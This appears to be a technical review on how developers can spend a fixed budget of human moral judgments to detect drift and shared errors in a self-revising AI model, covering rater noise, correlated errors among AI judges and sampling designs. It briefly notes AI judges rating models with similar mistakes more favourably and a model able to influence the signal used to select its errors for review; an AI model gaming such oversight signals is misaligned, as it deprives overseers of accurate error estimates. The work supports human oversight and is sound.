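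This helps explain why uncertain pairs worked for Asghari and colleagues. They used the labels on those pairs to train the reward model, which then scored all 16 answers. The main model learned mostly from clear pairs, which set the highest-scoring answers against the lowest-scoring ones. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, the selected pairs trained the main model directly. They also selected for large gaps, but all the answers came from one fairly small model, so even the largest gaps may have been small compared with those among answers from thirty models.

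That explanation does not account for every result. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) got their best results by comparing two answers that might each be the best, while training only the reward model. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, the same rule produced a worse reward model than random selection did.

AI judges may also make uncertain pairs look more useful than they would be with human judges. People are more likely to disagree when two answers are close in quality, so a developer might need several labels per pair to learn which answer most people prefer. In the experiments with AI judges, one label was often enough.

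### The experiment nobody here has run

None of these studies compares targeted with random human moral labels over several rounds of self-revision. CoAct included several rounds of self-labelling and a random baseline, but it covered maths and physics and used GPT-5 as the judge. RLTHF used some human judgments about harmful answers, but these were old labels that the researchers had partly reversed, and the AI labels came from GPT-4o, not the model being trained. The simulations of moral preference learning mentioned earlier concern individual people's preferences, not a model that trains on its own verdicts.

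A direct test would train two identical copies of a self-revising model. In every round, people would label the same number of cases for each copy, with targeted cases for one and random cases for the other. The rest of the training would have to match, including any repetition or filtering of labels. The test would need several runs, because a single collapse can distort an average, as it may have done in Oh and colleagues' results.

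After each round, the researchers would compare the two copies on a large set of cases that neither had trained on. If the verdicts are yes-or-no, people would need to judge only a random sample of the cases on which the copies disagree, as the previous section explained. If the copies disagreed on 5% of cases, 400 labels would be enough to estimate the difference between the copies' rates of agreement with people, with a standard error of at most 0.25 percentage points.

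## What does a human verdict on a changed case show?

People don't always give the same answer to the same moral question, though the calculations so far have mostly treated every human label as settled. They waver most on hard cases, which targeted selection tends to pick. So when people reject a new verdict, the developer needs to know how firmly they reject it and why.

### When chosen questions teach no more than random ones

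*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* used simulations to study how well selecting which cases to ask about works when people's answers are unsteady. In each case, a person decides which of two patients should get the only kidney. The patients differ in features such as years on the waiting list and years of life a transplant would add. Each simulated person gave every feature a weight and chose the patient with the higher weighted total. A program had to learn the weights from at most 50 of these choices, with no other information about the person. The researchers then checked how often it predicted the person's choice on 1,000 new pairs, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

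They compared three ways of picking the next pair. One was to pick at random. The *version-space* method picked the pair that came closest to a tie under the program's current estimate of the weights. The third was BALD, the rule described earlier, which picks the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. When the simulated people had fixed weights and never slipped, both active methods beat random questions every time. The researchers then made the people less orderly:

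| What changed | Where active selection kept its lead | Where it lost its lead |
|---|---|---|
| The person adopted new weights partway through | With five features, BALD was ahead again within about 20 questions, even after a complete change | With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random, or worse |
| The person did not simply add up weighted features | When only a few features affected each other's importance | When the person used if-then rules on a few features, or relied on many facts the program could not see |
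| The person slipped when two patients were nearly equal | BALD stayed ahead even with heavy noise | The version-space method fell back to the level of random questions as noise grew |
| The person's weights varied from question to question | When the variation was very small | Both methods, at almost every level of variation |

Changes of mind do so much damage because the active methods use earlier answers to choose later questions. Outdated answers keep leading the program to the wrong questions, whereas random selection is unaffected. A developer who picks cases by novelty relies on earlier human labels in a similar way. Picking cases where the model's verdict changed avoids this problem because it depends only on the answers of two versions of the model. The researchers suggest giving less weight to older answers, but that makes sense only if the developer knows that people's views are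 changing.

BALD and the version-space method probably differ in the third row because the version-space method selects near-ties, where these simulated people made the most mistakes, while BALD gives less priority to questions whose answers are noisy.

### How often people contradict themselves

Real people's answers vary too. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to judge 60 kidney comparisons a day for ten days, including the same six every day. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* reports that on some of these six, people departed from their usual choice 10 to 18% of the time, and seemed to do so more often when they found the choice difficult. The groups were small, with fewer than 50 people.

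In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Participants chose between pairs of patients described by eight features, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and much less consistent when different features favoured different patients.

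The researchers also estimated each person's weights and used them to measure how difficult a comparison was for that person. A comparison was more difficult when the two patients were closer to a tie, and people answered difficult comparisons less consistently. The version-space method looks for these near-ties, so with real people it would tend to select the questions that get the least reliable answers. A search for changed verdicts may do the same, because a model's verdict flips most easily where the model was nearly undecided. But a case that is close for a model may be easy for people, so a developer would have to measure how consistently people answer the selected cases.

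Unsteady people were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small models on each person's choices. One type of model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people whose answers and estimated weights both varied more than the median than it was for the 147 steadiest. In three of four tests, errors for the unsteady group also increased as more questions passed after training.

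Similar results appear in cases that don't involve kidneys. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rate them again about a week later. The seven-point scale ran from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Almost half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other, moving 3.6 points on average. More than half of the participants crossed on at least one dilemma, but only about 5% did so on three or more, so removing a few erratic raters would not solve the problem.

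Most of the switching looks like noise, though some of those people might have thought again and changed their minds for good reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of them back for a third round to check. A change made for a reason should usually last, but people who had already switched sides had about five times the odds of switching again. Only 16% reported that reflection or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and those people accounted for about a fifth of the switches between the first two rounds.

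A 14% switching rate corresponds to a slip rate of about 8%, because if a person slips with probability e each time, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e). The kidney studies measured how often people departed from their usual choice, which is closer to the slip rate, and found rates of up to 20% on hard comparisons. A slip rate of 30% would be pessimistic but possible if changed cases are unusually hard.

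### More cases or more raters?

Noise makes any preference among people look weaker than it is. Suppose that people, if they judged carefully, would side with the old verdict on 60% of the changed cases and with the new one on 40%. A rater who picks the wrong side 30% of the time will choose the old verdict on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of cases. In general,

observed margin = true margin × (1 − 2e),

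so a 20-point margin shrinks to 8 points. Without noise, 400 changed cases were enough to show the preference clearly. This table gives the number of ratings that would show it equally clearly with noise, if raters' errors are independent:

| Chance of picking the wrong side | How a 60–40 split looks to single raters | Ratings needed, one per case | Ratings needed, five per case |
|---|---|---|---|
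| 0% | 60–40 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 58–42 | 630 | 2,070 |
| 20% | 56–44 | 1,140 | 2,580 |
| 30% | 54–46 | 2,590 | 4,500 |

If individual raters are wrong 30% of the time, the developer needs about six and a half times as many cases as it would if raters made no errors. Taking the majority verdict of five raters cuts the error rate to 16%, and about 900 cases are then enough. But those 900 cases take 4,500 ratings, compared with 2,590 when one person rates each case.

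Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that this holds much more generally. With a large enough budget, one label per case gives the best chance of finding the better of two yes-or-no classifiers. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings with small budgets and found no exception. An example with three raters gives the intuition. Taking their majority vote makes the expected margin at most 1.5 times as large, whereas labelling three times as many cases divides chance variation by √3, or about 1.73.

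An important exception for moral drift is that single labels can mislead when people's mistakes favour the worse model. Suppose the new version is right on 55% of the changed cases, but its verdicts are unfamiliar. People recognise the right answer 60% of the time when the new version gives it, and 90% of the time when the old version does. Single raters would then prefer the old version on 62.5% of cases, and judging more cases would make the developer surer of the wrong conclusion. With five raters per case, the old version would still win 62%. With 101, the new version would win about 54%, because the majority in a group that large would usually be right. But if fewer than half of people recognised the new version's good verdicts, adding raters would increase the old version's lead.

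Errors may not be independent either. A strict rater who judges 20 cases will tend to be strict on all of them, so those 20 ratings contain less information than ratings from 20 different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect by resampling real ratings. They took social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, and simulated a good model and a worse one with 30% of its responses randomly altered. When they ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to tell the models apart by accuracy. When they kept each batch with its own raters, 2,500 was the smallest number they tested that was enough. A developer who wants to measure average drift should therefore ask many people for one rating each rather than give a small panel long lists of cases.

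Using several raters is worthwhile when the developer needs an answer on one particular case, perhaps because the case will serve as an example in the model's written principles. If each rater is wrong 30% of the time, about 15 independent raters are needed to reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 5%.

Measuring how divided people are also requires many raters per case. With five raters, an estimate of a 70–30 split has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and with 100 raters it is under 5. Pandita and colleagues also found that many raters per case helped, using 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters had judged for safety. A sample of 1,000 ratings was enough to compare models by how closely each matched the spread of human answers, but it worked best as 100 ratings on each of ten conversations. This doesn't contradict Dorner and Hardt, who assume that every case has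 a correct label and that disagreement is error.

### Four ways to read a rejection

Suppose the old version called it permissible for a restaurant to boil lobsters alive, and the new one calls it wrong. A hundred people judge the case, and 70 say "permissible". Even if noise cannot explain that majority, the result has at least four readings:

| Reading | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has drifted | Most people still reject the new verdict when they judge again, including after they read the best reasons for it |
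| The model has improved and people have not caught up | Many people accept the new verdict once they read about evidence that lobsters feel pain, and still accept it weeks later |
| People are divided | About 70 people keep saying "permissible" and about 30 keep saying "wrong" |
| The question was badly put | The split changes with the wording, or people want to know whether the cook could have stunned the lobsters first |

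The readings can overlap, since a model may improve on a question that also divides people. Even if people consistently reject a changed verdict, that doesn't prove the model has drifted. Majorities in many past societies accepted slavery, and would probably have kept accepting it no matter how often someone asked them. A developer can learn whether a human judgment is stable and survives counter-arguments without learning whether it is correct.

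### Should the human verdict stand?

The main argument for letting a human rejection stand is that the developer consults people because the model cannot check itself. If the developer can dismiss a rejection whenever the model produces a good argument, the model's reasoning becomes the standard again, and almost any drift can pass as moral progress. A capable model can argue well for either verdict. In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, rewarding a model for winning arguments made it more decisive without improving its judgment. People also have to live with the effects of the model's advice, which gives their considered views some authority even when they cannot explain them well.

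However, a first answer is often poor evidence of what someone thinks. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that if a person gives incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances, at least one must be mistaken. Without an independent way to tell which, it is hard to trust either. Many philosophers treat judgments about cases as open to revision. In *reflective equilibrium*, a person compares judgments about particular cases with general principles and revises either until they fit. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also cite experiments in which people changed a moral view after hearing a strong counter-argument, or after realising that the view conflicted with a principle they held. If every first answer were final, the model would learn people's mistakes and views they would give up after a few minutes' thought.

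The developer can respect both arguments by letting only people overturn a human verdict. It would keep a model's rejected verdict out of the training data for now, and reopen the case if people who had read the reasons on both sides came to accept that verdict and continued to do so. The drawback is that a model that is right before most people are would have to wait. In a self-revising model, this is usually less risky than letting the model overrule people, because the next version learns from any drift that gets through. The developer could require even stronger grounds for reopening settled cases, which can serve as fixed points.

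### Checks that help to tell drift from improvement

People should give their own verdict before they see either of the model's verdicts. If they then compare the model's two verdicts, these should appear in random order, with nothing to show which is newer or that a model wrote them. Otherwise some people may favour a verdict because it is familiar or because it is the latest. When people judge a case a second time, superficial changes to it make it harder for them to repeat their earlier answer from memory. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names, and Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left.

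The developer also needs to check how the question is asked. *Who Gets the Kidney?* warns that framing, wording and the available responses can affect the answers of both people and models. The developer can give different wordings to different groups and see whether the split in verdicts changes. People also need a way to say that they cannot decide. According to *Indecision Modeling* (2020), earlier kidney studies concentrated on strict preferences, in which one patient always comes out ahead. An undecided person who has to pick a side chooses almost at random, and the developer may mistake that choice for a real preference.

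A *second judgment after reasons* is the most direct test of whether people would agree with the AI's new verdict once they had considered the reasons for it. It needs a comparison group that judges the case twice without seeing the reasons, because some people will change their answer anyway, and those changes can lean in one direction. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, participants rated sacrificing someone for the greater good as less acceptable in the second session than in the first. If the new version of the AI had also become stricter about such sacrifices, repetition alone could make people seem persuaded by its reasons.

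Suppose 200 people reject the new verdict on lobsters. A random half read the strongest argument for each verdict, the other half read nothing, and a week later everyone judges again. If 35 of the 100 people who read the arguments now accept the new verdict, and 12 of the 100 who read nothing also do, the arguments account for the difference, a shift of about 23 percentage points. A third judgment some weeks later would show whether the change lasted. The arguments should be equally long and well written, and preferably come from people or a separate model. Even then, a lasting change shows only that the arguments persuaded people, so someone should also check the arguments' factual claims.

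It also helps to ask people why they answered as they did. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. The choices look the same either way, and the researchers conclude that choices alone cannot settle which preferences an AI should follow. Asking people for a short written reason, and for a fact that would change their mind, would often help distinguish the two. But people's explanations can be inaccurate, so they are best used alongside repeated judgments.

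The developer should keep a count of how many people gave each answer, because a model trained only on majority verdicts will learn to be equally sure of its verdict whether the vote was close or lopsided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* suggests that a model may need to learn the distribution of human choices instead of a single answer.

Even the full count cannot show whether the public is divided or hesitant. A 70–30 split could mean that 70% of people firmly hold one view and 30% the other. It could also mean that everyone leans the same way but gives the opposite answer 30% of the time. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases. Almost nobody in the divided group would change their answer, while 42% of the hesitant group would (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

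## Which moral errors escape targeted review?

Targeted selection can miss most of a model's errors. Suppose that the baseline version in the running example agreed with people on 93% of the million cases, which leaves 70,000 errors by people's standard. The new version corrected 8,000 of these and made 12,000 new ones, for a total of 74,000. The 62,000 it kept are *shared errors*, wrong verdicts on which the compared versions agree. They make up 84% of the total, and a search for changed verdicts will find none of them. Low churn leaves people fewer cases to judge again, but it also means that the two versions have most of their errors in common.

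Searches for low confidence and novelty will find some of the 62,000. An error escapes all three searches if both versions give the same verdict, the model's confidence in it is high, and people have already judged a similar-looking case.

### Errors that were there from the start

A mistake that the first version of a model learned in its original training can carry over to every later version, in which case comparing versions will show no change. A preference for doing nothing may be one such mistake. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to language models and to a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. Where the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people did. A second study with 490 people found the same. If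 the first and ninth versions of a self-revising model both advise inaction where most people would favor stepping in, comparing the two versions will not reveal the error.

Comparisons between models and people can depend on how the question is formatted. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that several earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up.

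A bias is easier to establish by comparing a model's own verdicts with each other. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) wrote 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", changing only whom the sentence was about. Nine models from six families labelled every version "fair" or "unfair". All nine called sentences about men fair less often than the same sentences about women, by 2 to 14 percentage points, and most called sentences about non-binary people fair even more often than those about women. Because only the person changed, at least some of those verdicts must be wrong. Yet two versions of a model that share this bias could agree on every case in the pool.

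Models from different companies also shared the bias. Fernandes and colleagues ranked the kinds of subject by how favourably each model treated them, and the rankings for xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemma 2 27B correlated at about 0.94.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 give little support for the idea that models rarely share errors. If they rarely did, a committee of several versions would solve much of the problem, because at least one version would usually give a different verdict.

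Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Two related Llama models from Meta gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same developer shared more wrong answers, but so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for a common developer or design.

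This measure doesn't carry over to yes-or-no verdicts, because two models that are both wrong then have only one answer they can give. What matters there is whether they go wrong on the same cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity that works for both kinds of question:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

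Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were unrelated. In the running example, the two versions are right on 93% and 92.6% of cases, so chance agreement is 0.93 × 0.926 + 0.07 × 0.074, or about 0.866. They agree on 98% of cases, which gives a similarity of 0.85 on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical verdicts.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained only a little of this trend.

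The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a large Llama model right on 67%, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. When a model revises its own verdicts, the judge is even more similar to the writer, so shared errors can pass straight into the training data.

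Other researchers have worked out how many independent judges a committee is really worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined vote is worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The figure describes how much averaging reduces chance error and does not predict the committee's accuracy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models that picked the better of two chatbot answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) to models that checked labels on products in online shops.

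| Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 judges, some from the same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's test, all nine models contradicted the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People's judgments on these items were not fully independent either, but by the same formula, the human annotators counted as 5.8 independent votes.

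Votes from related versions of a model add less. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 for judges from one model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. At 0.53, ten versions of one model would be worth 1.7 independent votes and a hundred would be worth 1.9, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the error correlation. The two versions in the running example have an error correlation of about 0.85, and at that level ten versions would be worth 1.2 votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows in a simplified model that shared errors keep the error rate of a majority vote from falling below a certain level, however many voters join. Retraining from the same starting point helps little. When Hossain and colleagues added a second copy of a judge that differed only in its random seed, the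 committee gained about a tenth of a vote.

None of these committees judged moral cases. The closest material was a set of answers that people had compared for safety. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right only 71% of the time on average on this set, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60.

### Related models that move away from people together

Shared errors can also appear later, if several models change in the same direction. In Kirgis's comparison with American raters, larger models' ratings were further from the human average than smaller models' ratings. Ratings from the newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were especially far from it. Kirgis also mapped all 21 models by how similar their ratings were, and models from the same developer tended to cluster.

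In one vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Suppose people rate this 2.0 on a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and two large models from one developer rate it 0.9 and 1.0. Comparing the two models would show almost no difference, although both ratings are at least one point below people's. Comparing them with a small, early model could reveal the gap, if the developer had not replaced that baseline with a more recent model.

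The cause of the movement is unknown. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. If so, developers who never shared a model could still produce the same departure by training for honesty. But the evidence is thin, with few vignettes and a single human sample published in 2015, and some of the distance may come from changes in people's views since then. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found the opposite trend, with larger models matching people's moral and political values more closely. A lower rating for disloyalty is also not necessarily an error, but a developer who compared only the large models with each other would not see the difference from people's ratings and so would have no reason to check whether it was one.

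### Errors the model is sure of

Suppose a manager reads an employee's private messages on a work phone. A model labels this "permissible" ten times out of ten, but most people who consider the case call it wrong. A search for low-confidence verdicts will rank this case last because the model's label never varies.

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) gives a sense of how large this group of errors can be. Six models learned to decline short factual questions when they had little confidence in their answers. They still answered 39% of all questions wrongly, and on 36% of all questions they were wrong but too confident for the method to flag the error. Most of the remaining errors were confident ones, as expected, because the models had declined many of the questions they would have got wrong with low confidence. The method then kept the confident wrong answers as training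 data, which is more worrying for a model that revises its own verdicts.

A model that can influence a selection signal, whether its confidence or anything else, makes that signal a weaker guide to its errors.

### Questions that are missing from the pool

Every method so far chooses from the case pool, so a moral question missing from the pool cannot be selected, even at random. A pool collected from English-language forums will contain many quarrels about weddings and flatmates but few about whether a family may spend a daughter's school fees on a grandfather's funeral. If a model writes the cases, it will tend to write about conflicts it already recognises. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites evidence that training on mostly English text skews models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A pool drawn from similar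 text would then contain the fewest cases on the questions the model is most likely to get wrong.

Suppose 5% of the moral questions users ask concern matters the pool doesn't cover, and the model agrees with people on only 60% of those. Its agreement across all questions is then 0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 91.4%. Even if people labeled the entire pool, they would still measure 93% agreement.

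### When people change and the model does not

A gap can also open when people change their views. Suppose most people once thought it harmless for parents to post photographs of their young children online, and most now think it wrong. Both versions of the model still answer "permissible" with 99% confidence. All three signals give the case low priority for review because the verdict hasn't changed, confidence is high, and the case resembles ones people judged years ago.

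Researchers who study *data streams*, in which cases arrive continuously and a model has to keep learning, use the term *concept drift* when the right label for a given case changes over time. *Active learning with drifting streaming data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) explains why the usual form of active learning handles concept drift badly. Selecting the most uncertain cases concentrates human labels near the *decision boundary*, where the model is about evenly split between two answers. If the right answers change far from that boundary, nobody is asked to label the cases there, so the model can't learn about the change.

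Zliobaite and colleagues developed three strategies that favour uncertain cases but add two safeguards. One spreads the labelling effort over time, so that it isn't used up before a change occurs. The other adds randomness to the choice of cases, so that confident answers might also be checked. In their experiments, the strategies responded well to unexpected changes, whichever cases they affected. But the experiments tested classifiers that learned from a stream of data, and moral opinion probably shifts more slowly and less cleanly than the labels in such data.

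Having people label randomly chosen cases would reveal the errors in the photographs example. If photograph cases make up 2% of the pool, a random sample of 500 will include about ten of them. Suppose people used to reject the model's verdict on 5% of these cases and now reject it on 70%. The developer would see about seven rejections, where the old rate would have produced one or none. Labeling the thousand cases on which the model is least confident might include no photograph cases.

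*Active learning for data streams* (2023) reviews some later methods that raise the labelling rate when a detector detects drift and lower it afterwards. This saves labels when there is little drift. But a detector that relies on errors in labelled cases can react only to changes in areas where people are still labelling cases.

### Partial remedies

Labeling randomly chosen cases can reach any error in the pool, but it finds rare errors slowly. The next section covers how many labels to set aside for this. Developers also have other methods, each of which helps with some of the errors that targeted review misses.

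A model from another developer may give a different verdict where all the versions share an error. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how unlikely one model's answer is according to a second model. For a one-word verdict, the measure is one divided by the probability that the second model gives to that word. If the second model gives "permissible" a 5% chance, the measure is 20, compared with about 1.1 at a 90% chance. On a broad multiple-choice exam, this measure identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. In one pairing of two models of about the same size, the AUROC rose from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.90. On trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better guide.

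Outside models are more useful for raising objections than for voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the models was right on 98.4%. A developer could therefore send people every case on which any outside model objects, but there may be a great many. In Kohli's test, the nine models disagreed among themselves on 681 of 1,000 items. Reviewing all 681 would have covered about 250 of the 280 items that the majority got wrong.

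Choosing very different models reduces the overlap in errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so many of the verdicts they flagged would be correct. An outside model also won't flag an error that it shares, such as the bias against sentences about men.

**Human-written probes.** People can write cases to test for a particular error, as Fernandes and colleagues did by changing only the subject of a sentence. This works even if every version and every outside model has the same bias, because the test relies on a human judgment that the two cases deserve the same verdict. However, probes only catch errors that their writers think to test for. For example, in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, passed the standard check of asking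 both whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it, with a bias too small to distinguish from zero. When neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", the model leaned towards whichever label stood for the affirmative answer, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The usual probe would have ranked it among the least biased models in the study. Probes are also poor at catching changes in people's views, unless their writers keep revising them.

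Users' complaints and corrections can add questions that nobody thought to include in the review pool, and they keep arriving as people's views change. But users report only what they notice and object to. A landlord who asks how to get rid of a tenant and receives advice that most people would call cruel has no reason to complain, and the tenant never sees the conversation. Users may also report verdicts they dislike more often than verdicts that are wrong, so people still have to judge the reported cases, and the number of reports is a poor measure of how common an error is.

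## How could a fixed number of human judgments be divided?

The developer in the running example can pay for 1,000 human labels in a pool of a million cases. Labels on changed cases show whether the new version has moved towards or away from human judgments, but they don't reveal errors that both versions make, so the developer also needs labels on unchanged cases. In one reasonable design, people judge a random 600 of the 20,000 changed cases and a random 400 of the 980,000 unchanged ones. The 400 labels on unchanged cases are called the *random reserve*.

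Earlier examples assumed that the old version agreed with people on 93% of cases. A real developer would not know that figure and would use the reserve to estimate it.

### From 368 rejections to an error rate

Suppose people reject the new verdict on 360 of the 600 changed cases, and the verdict that both versions share on 8 of the 400 unchanged ones. That is 368 rejections in 1,000 labels, or 36.8%. Reporting this raw rate would suggest that the model gets more than a third of moral questions wrong. The rate is high because changed cases make up 60% of the sample but only 2% of the pool.

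*Sampling weights* remove this tilt. A case's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, which is also the number of cases in the pool that it represents:

| Group | Cases in pool | Labels | Weight | Rejections | Estimated wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 20,000 | 600 | 33.3 | 360 | 12,000 |
| Unchanged | 980,000 | 400 | 2,450 | 8 | 19,600 |

The total is 31,600 wrong verdicts, or 3.2% of the pool. More than half of them come from the eight rejections in the reserve.

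The estimate of 19,600 errors among unchanged cases is much less certain than the estimate of 12,000. Its standard error is nearly 7,000 cases, compared with about 400 for the 12,000, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8,500 to 38,000.

Even if people had rejected none of the 400, the developer could not conclude that all the unchanged verdicts were correct. If a share p of them were wrong, the chance of drawing 400 without an error would be (1 − p)^400. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%, so up to about 7,350 unchanged verdicts could still be wrong. This limit on p is roughly three divided by the number of labels, so halving it takes twice as many labels.

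Careless labels matter more in the reserve than among the changed cases. If each person picks the wrong answer by accident 2% of the time, 400 labels on correct verdicts will produce about eight rejections. Asking five more people about each rejected case would take only 40 labels and would expose most of these slips.

### How the split affects precision

The best split depends on what the developer most wants to know. This table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, of the change in agreement between the two versions and of the new version's overall error rate. It assumes the rejection rates above, 60% and 2%:

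| Changed / unchanged labels | Error in the change | Error in the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 0.06 | cannot be estimated |
| 600 / 400 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 300 / 700 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 67 / 933 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 from the whole pool at random | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The 600/400 split measures the change very well, but it measures the overall rate less well than an ordinary random sample. The 300/700 split measures both better than the random sample, and the fall of 0.4 points in the running example would still be clear. The 67/933 split gives the most precise overall rate. It follows a standard rule called *Neyman allocation*, in which each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its answers. The unchanged cases get most of the labels because there are 49 times as many of them, even though their answers vary little.

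A larger reserve is also less likely to miss a whole type of error. If both versions make the same mistake on 2,000 unchanged cases, a reserve of 400 has a 44% chance of including none of them, and a reserve of 700 has a 24% chance. A developer who worries mainly about shared errors should therefore put well over half the labels into the reserve.

### Giving every case its own chance of selection

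Dividing cases only into changed and unchanged is crude, because the model may have low confidence in an unchanged case, or the case may be unlike any that people have judged. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives a more general method, in which each case can have its own chance of selection and a computer's predictions fill in for missing labels.

To estimate an error rate this way, let Yᵢ be 1 if people would reject the model's verdict on case i and 0 if they would accept it. Let fᵢ be a prediction of Yᵢ, and πᵢ the chance that the developer sends the case to people. Finally, let ξᵢ be 1 if the developer does send it and 0 if not. For a pool of N cases,

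estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ [ fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ ].

The first term, fᵢ, is available for every case because it takes only computing time. The difference Yᵢ − fᵢ is the prediction error, which the developer can learn only by asking people. The factor ξᵢ/πᵢ is zero for a case nobody judged and equals the sampling weight for a case somebody judged.

For example, a case might have a predicted rejection of 0.1 and a 3% chance of selection, although people would in fact reject it. If people judge it, it contributes 0.1 + 0.9/0.03 = 30.1 to the sum. If they don't, it contributes 0.1. The average is 0.03 × 30.1 + 0.97 × 0.1 = 1, the correct value. So bad predictions do not bias the estimate, as long as every case that could be wrong has some chance of selection. The 600/400 design is essentially a simple version of this method, with a prediction of zero for every case and selection chances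 of 3% and 0.04%.

Predictions do affect how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. Its variance is

(1/N) × [ Var(Y) + average of (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1) ],

so a case adds a great deal when its prediction is badly wrong and its chance of selection is small. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when each case's chance is proportional to the expected size of the prediction's mistake. For yes-or-no questions, Zrnic and Candès measure this as 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "yes". A case with p = 0.5 scores 1 and a case with p = 0.99 scores 0.02, which makes the first 50 times as likely to go to people. In their experiments on opinion surveys, census records and proteins, the method saved up to 80% or more of the labels that a random sample without predictions would have needed.

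The predictions should come from a separate model, not the one under test. *Active Testing* explains that when a model is used to predict its own mistakes, its predictions can't differ from its own verdicts, so its stated uncertainty is the only guide. The paper recommends a separate predictor, preferably a different kind of model, that the developer retrains as labels arrive. For a self-revising model, this could be another developer's model trained on the human labels collected so far.

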